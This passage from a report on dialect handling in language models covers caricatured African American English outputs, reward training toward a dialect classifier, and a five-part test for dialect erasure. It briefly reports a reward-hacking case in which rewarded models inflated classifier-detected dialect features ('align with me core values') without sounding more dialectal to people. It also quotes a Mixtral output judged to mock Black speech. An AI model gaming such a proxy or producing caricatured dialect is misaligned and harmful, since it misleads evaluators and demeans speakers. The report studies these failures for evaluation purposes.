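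On a scale from −2 to 2, raters gave GPT's interview continuations 1.18 for containing AAE features, and the speakers' real words only 0.18. Using more dialect than real people do is a warning sign of caricature. For social media posts, Llama's continuations scored 0.14 for sounding like mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real ones. One Mixtral continuation spelled "to" as "tuh" and "my" as "mah", and a rater strongly agreed that it made fun of Black speech. Average scores hide such cases, and one insulting reply may make someone stop using the assistant.

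Painter and colleagues ran into the same problem when they rewarded models for using dialect. Their reward gave 80% of the weight to a classifier that detected dialect features and the rest to preserving meaning. The training method GRPO produced the most dialect features, but people did not judge its output the most dialectal in any of the three varieties tested. One rewarded model wrote of decisions that "align with me core values", which uses a real Northern British feature in a sentence few people would say. The ranking of methods is uncertain because each variety had only two raters, whose agreement was modest, but a count of dialect features is clearly a poor target for training.

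Training towards dialect with GRPO also lowered Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, the set of reasoning tasks used earlier, from 45.6 to 30.7, although Qwen's score rose.

Speakers may also want an assistant to sound local without talking like a friend. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects strongly preferred replies adapted for an assistant to replies that kept the features of users' messages. One commented that an assistant shouldn't copy "like", "ye" or "youse", and another praised a reply in Indian English for avoiding filler words.

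A simple way to respect these differences is to separate working out the answer from expressing it in a dialect, as *Finding A Voice* (2025) does in describing chatbots for African American users. The assistant can then settle the facts before writing the reply in the variety the user has selected. That last step can still introduce errors or caricature, so it needs its own check. *Rejected Dialects* argues that AAE speakers should have the power to make such decisions, which means involving them before launch, not only asking them to rate the finished product.

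### A test for dialect erasure

Accuracy alone can't detect erasure, because a system could answer every question correctly and return every edited text in standard English. A fuller test has five parts:

1. Accuracy on human-written dialect. Speakers write the requests, and the tester applies the acceptance test given earlier.
2. Meaning. The tester writes pairs that a careless translation would merge, such as "He be working" and "He working", and asks whether he is at work now. The second sentence says that he is, and the first leaves it open. A system that treats them alike fails, whatever its average accuracy. If it translates messages, speakers also compare a sample of translations with the originals.
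3. Unrequested edits. The tester supplies texts in the dialect and asks for something unrelated, such as moving a dinner from six to seven. Any other change to the wording counts as a fault, unless the user asked for standard English. Finding no faults in 100 edits still allows a true rate of up to about 3%, so a product meant for editing needs a larger sample.
4. Reply register. The assistant answers the same request in both varieties, and the tester compares length, reading ease and tentative language as well as correctness. Speakers then rate any dialect replies for exaggeration and mockery. The tester reports the share of bad replies, not just the average rating.
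5. User control. A user who writes in AAE can choose standard replies, and one who wants AAE replies can get them. The choice still holds many messages later, changes nothing in the user's own text, and doesn't lower the accuracy of the answers.
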